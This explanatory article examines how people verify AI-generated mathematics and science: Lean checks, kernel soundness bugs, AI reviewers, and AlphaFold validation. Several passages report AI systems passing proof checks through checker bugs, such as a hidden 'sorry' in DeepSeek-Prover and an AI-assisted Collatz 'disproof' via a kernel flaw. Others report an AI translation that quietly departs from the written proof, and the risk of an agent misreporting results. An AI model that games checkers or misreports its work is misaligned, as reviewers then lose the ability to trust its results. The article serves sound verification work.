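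This mistake would come to light when somebody tried to prove the statement, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone had mistakenly added the conditions that the numbers are positive and that c is smaller than a, the statement would be trivially true, because aⁿ alone would be bigger than cⁿ. A proof would compile but leave out every hard case. No program can detect such a mistake by itself, because it has only the code and not what the author meant, so somebody has to read the statement.

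For the Riemann hypothesis there isn't much to read. The zeta function ζ takes a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and gives another complex number. When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function from there to every other s except 1. Alpöge's main theorem uses a definition of the hypothesis that Mathlib already contained. It considers every complex number s that meets three conditions:

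- ζ(s) = 0;
- s is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number;
- s is not 1.

The hypothesis is that the real part of every such s is ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the definition by removing one condition at a time. Without the second condition, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. The third condition excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction gives it an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. When the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, it lacked this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem at 1. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Because the value isn't 0, the condition makes no difference.

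Alpöge's release contains four more theorems. Three concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Mathlib had no statements for these, so the release uses its own, which fewer experts had read. These statements require the real part of s to be greater than 0, because some of the functions have zeros elsewhere that would make the statements false. All five statements total about twenty lines, so a specialist can read them in full.

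Mathematicians can also test the main statement indirectly. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where e^γ is about 1.781. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality. The inequality does not mention the zeta function, so even if Mathlib's definition of ζ contained an unnoticed error, it would still have a proof, and mathematicians could get from there to the Riemann hypothesis by Robin's argument on paper.

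The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the simple ones are the building blocks of the others, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. Under the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the theorem in 2026. Mathlib lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

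Buzzard thinks the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. The proof is much weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad. An entry that covered many groups at once would make the theorem easier to prove, and only a reader could catch the error.

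Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, but famous problems at least attract expert readers. In a discussion among Lean users that began with Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Timothy Chow observed that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a formal theorem matches a little-known one in a preprint. Sometimes the mismatch is obvious. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

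### Does the code compile?

To compile the code, a computer runs the author's commands, builds the full proof and passes it to the kernel. This catches a lot of bad work. Rute noted that proofs from cranks and AI systems often fail to compile.

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof. He put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because code from an AI system could in theory delete all his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. Ullrich (2026), who helps develop Lean, counted 60,475 modules in the proof, seven times as many as in Mathlib. Buzzard told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

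Buzzard was an outsider checking the work of a closed model, and he was short of hardware. Access to the model's weights would not have helped him. The company whose proof he was checking also supplied the computer, which was a little awkward, but the code was public and anyone with the money could rent a similar machine.

The Riemann proof was larger still. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that it took about 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded on the day of the release that all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors at MIT. By the next day, dozens of people had reported the same result, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had also produced identical copies of the exported proof, a file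 containing every definition and step in a basic form that a kernel can read. One of these builds ran in a sandbox without a network connection, so the code couldn't have fetched anything from outside.

### Does it prove that statement?

Code that compiles proves something, but not necessarily what it appears to prove. Somewhere in 17 million lines of code, an author could redefine "RiemannHypothesis" to mean 1 = 1. The last line would still look like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a reader would be unlikely to find the redefinition.

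An author can also assume too much. Lean lets people add their own axioms and write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that unfinished work compiles. A single command lists everything a theorem assumes. For all five of Alpöge's theorems, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these are that equivalent statements are equal, that one can pick an object from any nonempty collection, and that one can treat related objects as equal by ignoring their differences.

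This command can expose bad proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a bogus proof a few lines long that Lean marked as checked. Its list of assumptions has a fourth entry, which appears when a proof relies on the result of running compiled code and not on the kernel alone. A year earlier, a reader noticed that some proofs in a paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a Chinese AI system for writing Lean, were invalid. The system had found a command that, because of a bug, could fail and leave a "sorry" behind without warning. Niels Voss recalled the case in Rute's discussion and noted that the list of assumptions would have revealed the problem.

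Lean's *Comparator* checks for both redefinitions and extra assumptions. Somebody other than the proof's author first writes a challenge file, which states the theorem using only Mathlib and has "sorry" in place of the proof. Comparator compiles the submitted code in a sandbox and exports the proof. It then confirms that the submitted theorem and the one in the challenge are the same, including every definition they rely on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Finally, the kernel checks the exported proof.

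In December 2025 Rute wasn't sure that anybody used Comparator. Eleven months later volunteers wrote a challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis within a day of the release. Comparator and a second, separately written tool both found that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. With its supporting definitions and theorems, the challenge ran to 51,692 entries, too many to compare by eye. Sutherland also confirmed that the copies of Mathlib's 8,322 compiled files used in the check were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

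The comparison covers only the Lean statement. If a written proof comes with the code, the Lean check may not show that the written argument works. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem. Alpöge avoided the problem by not releasing a written proof.

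### Does it exploit a kernel bug?

If a kernel accepts a proof of even one contradiction, it can accept a proof of any statement, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. A bug that lets a kernel accept a proof of a contradiction is called a soundness bug, and somebody found one in Lean in July 2026.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. He had made it with the help of AI, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that, while processing a certain complicated kind of definition, Lean's kernel lost track of one part and never checked it, so a proof could hide a meaningless expression there. The error was in the program, not in the logical rules it implements. Three days after Kumar published the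 disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the method to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

Lean (2026) acknowledges in the notes for the repaired version that Comparator would not have stopped a proof like this, because it relied on the same kernel. The usual safeguard is to run the proof through a second, independently written kernel. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. It did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but a week-old copy of nanoda had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept expressions like the hidden one. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

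Suppose two kernels each accept one invalid proof in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, only one invalid proof in a million will get past both. This calculation works for honest mistakes but underestimates the risk when a person or an AI system is looking for flaws, because a search can combine a bug in one kernel with a different bug in the other. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug, which the bug's discoverer had filed shortly before.

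AI has also made such bugs easier to find and repair. According to Lean, Patrick Hulin had found a different soundness bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol days before the Collatz episode. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found several more errors. Nanoda would have rejected a proof that exploited any of these later errors.

Some researchers expect that a bad proof will eventually pass the checks anyway. The blog post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* offers a wager that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to find. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, is less worried about AI systems cheating on their own initiative. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he writes that he had not yet seen an AI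 agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. The DeepSeek case is perhaps a partial exception, although that bug was outside the kernel and the system may have stumbled on it.

#### Checkers with their own proofs

Breitner argues that the real remedy is a verified checker, one with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false statement. He first tried a slightly different approach, asking Claude on 30 July to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, as it ran. This worked for a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. His later program, con-leche, has a proof that covers the whole checker, so it doesn't need a new justification for each theorem.

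The guarantee holds as long as set theory is free of contradictions, which nearly all mathematicians already assume. Under that assumption, it also rules out flaws in Lean's logical rules, which running more ordinary kernels cannot do because every kernel could follow flawed rules perfectly. A 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, cited by Hales, had already given some reassurance about the rules by translating set theory into a close relative of Lean's logic, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some added assumptions about very large infinite sets. A verified checker goes further because its proof is about the program that people run, though they still have to trust the computer that runs it.

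#### The Riemann proof in several kernels

Sutherland ran the exported proof through both kinds of checker on the day of the release. nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 parallel threads, and con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. That comes to about 37 thread-hours for nanoda and 3.5 for con-leche. Alpöge's timeline for finding the proof with Claude covers nearly six weeks. Checking is this fast partly because the slow work of compiling, including searching and simplifying, is finished before a kernel receives the exported file.

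lean4lean passed every module too. Five of the 175,187 initially hit a limit on the number of steps, and Sutherland reran them with a higher one. Lean's own kernel accepted all the modules when he replayed them, but its run over the single exported file was slower because it used only one thread. The communities' statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, while Maier describes that run as still unfinished on the following morning. So the announcement may have been slightly ahead of the evidence on this one point, although several other kernels had already accepted the same file.

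On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, with about 76,000 lines in its most compact form. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running this version in Comparator's strictest mode at the University of Waterloo. After five hours all six kernels, including Lean's own, had accepted it. The short proof uses a newer version of Mathlib, and Sutherland cautions that nobody has formally checked that all the underlying definitions are equivalent in the two versions. The definition of the hypothesis itself is written the same way in both.

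### Who has to run the checks

Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, at Waterloo, both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running programs. An Anthropic model therefore helped both to find the proof and to test it. However, Claude Code did not judge the proof. It started programs such as nanoda, whose results depend on the program and the file, regardless of who starts them.

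Claude Code could still have tested the wrong file or misreported a result. To let others rule this out, Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs, the exact commands and a hash of each file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character. A sceptic can download the proof (7.7 gigabytes compressed), compare the hashes and run con-leche without any AI tool, which would reveal a false report of success. The run needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

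Most people will never repeat the check. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such theorems, but would not claim to know they are true without having studied the proofs. This description fits most readers, who rely on other people's reports that the programs ran and accepted the proof. But they are not relying on Anthropic alone, since mathematicians at several universities separately got the same result, and any of them could have reported a failure.

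Joining them has also become easier. Volunteers had tried to shrink Alpöge's original code by deleting whatever the final theorems didn't use, but this could remove only about 8% of it, because most of the code builds mathematical tools that the argument needs. Sernau's group rewrote the proof instead. Jay reports that a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the compact version in one to two hours if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. Many desktop computers are that powerful.

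## Proofs written for human readers

Most mathematicians still write proofs in prose for other mathematicians. They leave out steps they expect an expert to supply, often with a phrase such as "it is easy to see". A proof assistant's kernel would reject a proof with a missing step, but a human reader has to work out what the author had in mind, which can take minutes or weeks. Checking a prose proof usually still takes less work than finding it, though the difference is much smaller than with a proof in Lean.

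Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes the same difficulty for scientific papers in general. An author starts with a network of claims, each resting on certain evidence and assumptions, and flattens it into text that reads smoothly from start to finish. The author organises the argument once, but every referee and later reader who wants to check it has to rebuild the network first. Ma adds that writing a plausible paper used to take so much time and skill that the effort kept out a lot of unreliable work. AI has removed much of that effort without making checking comparably easier.

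### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an internal model on GitHub. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

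The model spent an average of about three hours on each result. If a referee needed one week per paper, checking all 722 would take one person about 14 years. OpenAI can produce twice as many papers by running twice as many computers, but the number of people who can referee them stays the same.

Lean code would relieve the referees of much of this work, but most of the papers don't have any. Published counts differ. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Buzzard wrote in his 12 November guide on Xena that around 45% of the papers have at least some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, perhaps fewer than the number of papers because several papers can deal with one theorem. The number of results also varies, since Torres cites a Quanta Magazine article that gives 377 instead of 372.

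The Lean code for about 38 of these 290 leaves out the paper's main theorem. One of them is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive but which does not prove the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before finishing some of the formalisations.

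OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error, which invalidated an argument in that paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have caught a mistake of this kind. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other papers. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal for mathematics at this level. These 17 papers are about 2% of the total, but they include only the errors noticed within four days.

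Nobody seems to have published a count of the papers mathematicians have checked since then. Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that people had still not tested the Lean code systematically, although he had no reason to expect failures. The papers without Lean code can't be tested this way, so somebody has to read them.

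Readers also have little besides the text to help them. OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Friedman points out in *Proofs and Prompts* that every paper lists its author as "OpenAI", so a reader who gets stuck has no named mathematician to write to. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, set up a procedure for revising papers and intends to improve their exposition in future.

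### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

Suppose a paper does come with Lean code, and the code states the main theorem correctly and passes every check. The theorem is then true, but the argument in the paper may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

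is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof, which claims that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. Neither claim is right. At x = 0 the product is −1, but p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this proof in Lean, and it returned code that compiled. The code used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the theorem because a square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1. ChatGPT had replaced the faulty proof with a correct one, so a reader who took the compilation as evidence for the written argument would have been misled.

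An AI system's translation of a proof into Lean can depart from the original text whenever the only test is whether Lean accepts it. The system writes a draft, runs it through Lean, and revises it until it passes. A faithful translation of a wrong proof will never pass, so the system has to depart from the text exactly where the text is wrong. It may also depart from a correct text if another route is easier.

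Bastounis and colleagues found such departures in the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released in September. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a smooth function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and averages to zero. The lemma constructs another function, N⁻¹F, whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. It then limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m can be:

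‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Here ‖F‖ᵣ is the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, and C is a constant that depends on m but not on F. The closest theorem in the Lean code has a different constant, K, and needs five extra derivatives of F instead of four:

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. One can write F as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Going from F to N⁻¹F can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by another kᵐ. But if F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. After both enlargements, the waves still shrink at least as fast as 1/k³, which is fast enough in two dimensions for their sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/k⁴, which requires one more derivative of F.

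This calculation supports the paper's version, so the mismatch doesn't suggest a mistake. Lean has confirmed only the weaker bound, though. That is enough for the main theorem, but a mathematician who applied Lemma 8.6 to a function with only m + 4 bounded derivatives would be relying on the paper's written proof.

A second, larger mismatch occurs in a bound involving the fluid's pressure. The paper cites a known theorem here, but the Lean proof does not use that theorem and arrives at a bound containing an additional quantity. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

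Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They advise that the paper go through the same peer review as any other. They also argue that faithful translation is harder in general than the halting problem, because mathematical prose can contain ambiguities that no computer could resolve in every case. This result applies to a method that would have to work on every possible text. People can still compare one paper with one Lean file, though Bastounis and colleagues found even two such comparisons delicate and very time-consuming.

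### How far AI reviewers help

Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT that Lemma 8.6 worried them, and it found the mismatch there in under three and a half minutes. An AI system that could find errors without a hint would save referees a lot of time.

Early results were discouraging. The SPOT benchmark of 2025 tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model found 21% of the errors, and only about 6% of the problems it reported were among the 91. *The Verification Bottleneck* also gives 21% as the share of manuscript errors that "current AI" detects, but the models SPOT tested are now well over a year old.

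Newer models are not necessarily better judges. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested groups of AI agents that criticise scientific claims before ruling on them. The tests covered biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements of novelty. With the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, the agents often answered "uncertain" and so failed to accept true claims. With GPT-5.4, they accepted nearly every claim, and three quarters of those they accepted were false.

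A reviewer can reject a valid proof or accept an invalid one, and these mistakes have different consequences. If only one candidate proof in a hundred is valid, a program that rejects everything is right 99% of the time but useless. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the share of valid proofs that an AI reviewer may reject, for example to 5%, and ask how many invalid proofs it can reject within that limit. Experts then read the proofs that the AI reviewer did not reject.

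The OSVerify system divides the work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in smaller and smaller pieces. The validator receives one alleged error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator confirms any serious error. The design relies on the idea that judging a particular objection is easier than judging a whole proof.

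Nie and colleagues tested it on problems with known solutions. The reviewer could not see those solutions or use Lean. They compared the method with asking a model to judge the whole proof many times and counting the votes. The percentages below are the shares of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reviewer.

| Method | Competition problems (Putnam100) | Research-level problems (FirstProof-Eval) |
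|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 90% | 62% |

OSVerify reduced the number of invalid proofs left for experts by an average of 46% across the benchmarks, or 57% with the trained validator. Nie and colleagues chose fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the reviewer to solve, so stronger models might do better.

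Even at the best research-level figure, experts would still have many proofs to read. If 10 of 1,000 candidate proofs are valid, the trained version would pass nine or ten of them and about 370 invalid ones. An expert would then read about 40 proofs for each valid one, compared with 100 without the filter. Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by only about 2.5.

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 of OpenAI's 722 preprints and report that it found mistakes in every one. This is a bad sign for the other papers, but the sample is small, and we can't infer much about the rest unless Nie and colleagues chose the 11 at random. A mistake in a proof also doesn't necessarily mean the theorem is false.

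#### Masullo's draft

AI reviewers can also read human work. On 20 November, a few hours after Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same result without using AI. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) reports that Masullo had worked on it for 12 years. He builds on a formula that Alain Connes proved in 1998 for finitely many primes at a time, and tries to extend it to all primes.

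Brian Conrad, another Stanford mathematician, had been reading the draft for months and had given Masullo extensive comments. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford and consult experts for another year before publishing anything. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added a note, which Torres quotes, saying that several people had reported problems they had found in the proof with the help of different AI models.

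A reported problem may be a misreading, and authors can sometimes repair a real one. Refereeing exposed a gap in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993, and he and Richard Taylor fixed it the following year. Still, AI models gave readers specific objections to a 940-page draft within hours, and an expert can examine an objection much faster than the whole draft.

### Does it matter who wrote the proof?

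Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed that mathematicians should accept AI-generated proofs only after formal verification. Lean users debated her proposal in Buzzard's thread *Discussion* (2025). Timothy Chow objected that an argument's origin shouldn't matter once people have properly checked it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied that people who search for a proof learn from their failed attempts and from comparing their ideas with earlier work. Some of what they learn shapes how they write the proof, including its notation and the order of its steps. A machine's proof can pass every test and still lack this "penumbra of additional insight and understanding".

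Chow agreed that insight was valuable but thought Riehl was mainly worried about a flood of mathematics that sounds right but is wrong. Chow had disliked the idea of holding AI to a higher standard than people, then wondered whether doing so might be useful. Most mathematicians saw no value in proof assistants, but they also loathed proofs by language models, so they might come to accept proof assistants as a remedy for such proofs.

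Riehl confirmed that she meant to set a higher standard for AI, and her reason concerns truth as well as insight. A human author's understanding is evidence for a theorem beyond what appears on the page. The author can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake.

Chow and Riehl can both be right, because the author's reliability hardly matters once several kernels have accepted a proof but matters a great deal when the check is weak. A referee reading a long prose proof once can easily miss an error, so it matters whether the author tends to be right and can answer questions. This puts OpenAI's papers without Lean code at a disadvantage, because outsiders know little about how often the model makes mistakes and cannot ask it what it meant by a particular step.

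The proposal also raises practical problems. Many proofs are partly human and partly mechanical. Chow had served on a committee that awarded the Robbins Prize to a proof that depended on Mathematica, commercial software whose source code users cannot see, and asked whether the new rule would have disqualified that proof. Chow also predicted that many people would lie about using AI if admitting it meant months of work in Lean. That objection is weaker now that AI systems can do much of the translation into Lean.

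### Truth and understanding

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge and colleagues released three results that they had obtained with a great deal of help from AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists them in order of how "digested" they were:

1. A proof that an ideal fluid without friction can develop a singularity with no outside force. It has a paper that people can read.
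2. A proof of the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. OpenAI's result in September had needed an outside force. People can technically read the paper, and the general strategy is clear, but it needs more work to become a properly written proof.
3. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation, which existed only in Lean.

The ranking concerns how well people understand why the theorems are true. It has little to do with how certain the theorems are, because all three came with Lean code.

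Friedman illustrates the difference with a simple example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can cross a circle at most twice. A person who tries to picture a third crossing soon sees that the line has already left the circle and can't get back in. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted a proof would be just as justified in believing the statement, but wouldn't see why it's true.

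The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case of knowing that a result is true without knowing why. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called the 250,000-page figure for the prose version a joke and put the real length at about 60,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, reading that would still take more than eight years. Mathematicians can at least talk to Alpöge, and Tao expects this to help them work out the proof's strategy.

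Understanding matters because mathematicians often value a famous problem mainly for the methods people must invent to solve it. In a post of 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, so a proof either way would hardly change what they do. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution might answer the question but spoil it as a source of further advances.

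### The load on reviewers

A scientific community can keep filtering out unreliable papers only while its members can handle the total work of checking, which depends on the number of papers and the effort each one takes. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve this problem. Paper mills, businesses that sell bogus papers, can keep using cheap, unreliable systems as long as journals and employers reward papers that merely look plausible.

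Ma writes that in October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before submission. These articles summarise existing research, and AI can write them quickly. The rule moves the work of checking them from arXiv's moderators to journals and conferences, which have the same shortage of reviewers. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference.

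Ma would rather make authors do more of the work by including a "blueprint" with each paper. This diagram would list each claim along with the evidence and assumptions it depends on, so that a reviewer could check one link without reconstructing the rest. Mathematicians already use such diagrams to divide up large Lean projects. In Buzzard's thread, Tao suggested a compromise for proofs, in which authors would formalise only the most intricate part and justify the rest in the traditional way. If OpenAI had done this for the paper with the sign error, it might have caught the mistake before building two more papers on it.

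## Molecular structures, new materials and synthesis routes

A computer can check a Lean proof completely because the files contain everything the theorem depends on. It can't fully check a predicted molecule this way, because the prediction is about a physical molecule that may or may not exist. Inexpensive checks on the file can show that a prediction is wrong, but confirming that it is right requires a measurement, so the cost of confirmation depends on the laboratory work involved.

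### The geometry of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. It outputs coordinates for the atoms in ångströms. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 Å apart.

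Anyone can check the distances in such a file with school geometry. Each amino acid has a central carbon atom, and the central carbons of neighbouring amino acids are nearly always about 3.8 Å apart. If one is at (0, 0, 0) and the next is at (2.0, 3.0, 1.2), the distance is √(2.0² + 3.0² + 1.2²) = √14.44 = 3.8 Å, so the pair passes. If the second atom were at (1, 1, 1), the distance would be only 1.7 Å and the structure would be physically impossible.

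Programs run thousands of such tests in seconds, looking for bonds of the wrong length, atoms that overlap, and combinations of angles that real proteins rarely adopt. PoseBusters, a free program from the University of Oxford, tests predictions of how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits in a protein. Its checks include whether rings that should be flat are flat and whether the molecule overlaps with the protein. All these tests need only the coordinates, so they work on the output of a closed model.

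A structure can pass every geometry check and still be wrong. A protein chain can rotate around many of its bonds without changing their lengths, so one chain has an enormous number of shapes with good geometry. A model that has learned from real structures is likely to produce one of these shapes even when its prediction is wrong.

### The model's own confidence

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score is the model's estimate of how well the distances around that amino acid will match an experimental structure. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence.

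In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared the scores with actual errors. They aligned each prediction with the published experimental structure and measured the distances between matching central carbons. For comparison, they did the same with pairs of experimental structures, each pair showing one protein in two different crystals.

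| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The scores are clearly informative, but they are not independent evidence. The same network produces the score and the coordinates from the same input, so whatever causes an error in the predicted shape may also make the score wrong. A reader who trusts a score of 95 is relying on the network's record with other proteins. Outsiders can check that record without the weights by comparing published scores with structures that experimenters measure later.

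They can also correct scores that are too high or too low. AlphaFold has separate scores for how well it has predicted the surface where two proteins meet. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts these into probabilities that a prediction is good enough by a standard measure. For example, if 60 out of 100 past predictions with scores near 0.8 were good, a new prediction with a score of 0.8 would have about a 60% chance of being good, provided that it resembles the old ones. The conversion requires scores and measured structures but no access to the model.

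Other AI systems are much worse at judging their own predictions. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on protein structures. With access to databases of known sequences and structures, the agents did reasonably well, but they were barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts.

### Comparing predictions with X-ray data

To measure a protein's structure, crystallographers usually grow a crystal of the protein and shine X-rays through it. They use the resulting pattern to compute a density map, which shows where the electrons are, and then fit the atoms into the map. Cryo-electron microscopy produces a similar map from images of many frozen copies of the protein.

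The X-ray detector records how strong each outgoing beam is, but not how its waves line up with those of the other beams. Crystallographers need both to compute the map, and they often borrow the missing information from a similar structure. According to the review *AlphaFold two years on*, an AlphaFold prediction can now supply it, even in some cases where every previously known structure had failed. AI has therefore made the check itself easier, but using a prediction this way risks biasing the map toward it. To guard against this, crystallographers set aside some of the measurements, build their model from the rest, and test how well it predicts the ones they set aside. The free R value measures the mismatch, so lower is better.

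Terwilliger and colleagues tested how well AlphaFold's predictions agree with X-ray data, not just with other people's interpretation of the data. For 215 protein structures deposited in a public archive between December 2021 and May 2022, they computed new density maps from the X-ray measurements without using the deposited structures. They kept the 102 cases with a free R value of 0.30 or better. The maps started from AlphaFold predictions, so any remaining bias would probably favour AlphaFold.

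The predictions matched the maps much less well than the deposited structures did, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.86 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Part of the gap arose because some predictions were slightly distorted overall, with each part roughly right but misplaced relative to the others. When the researchers corrected the predictions for this distortion, their average rose to 0.67.

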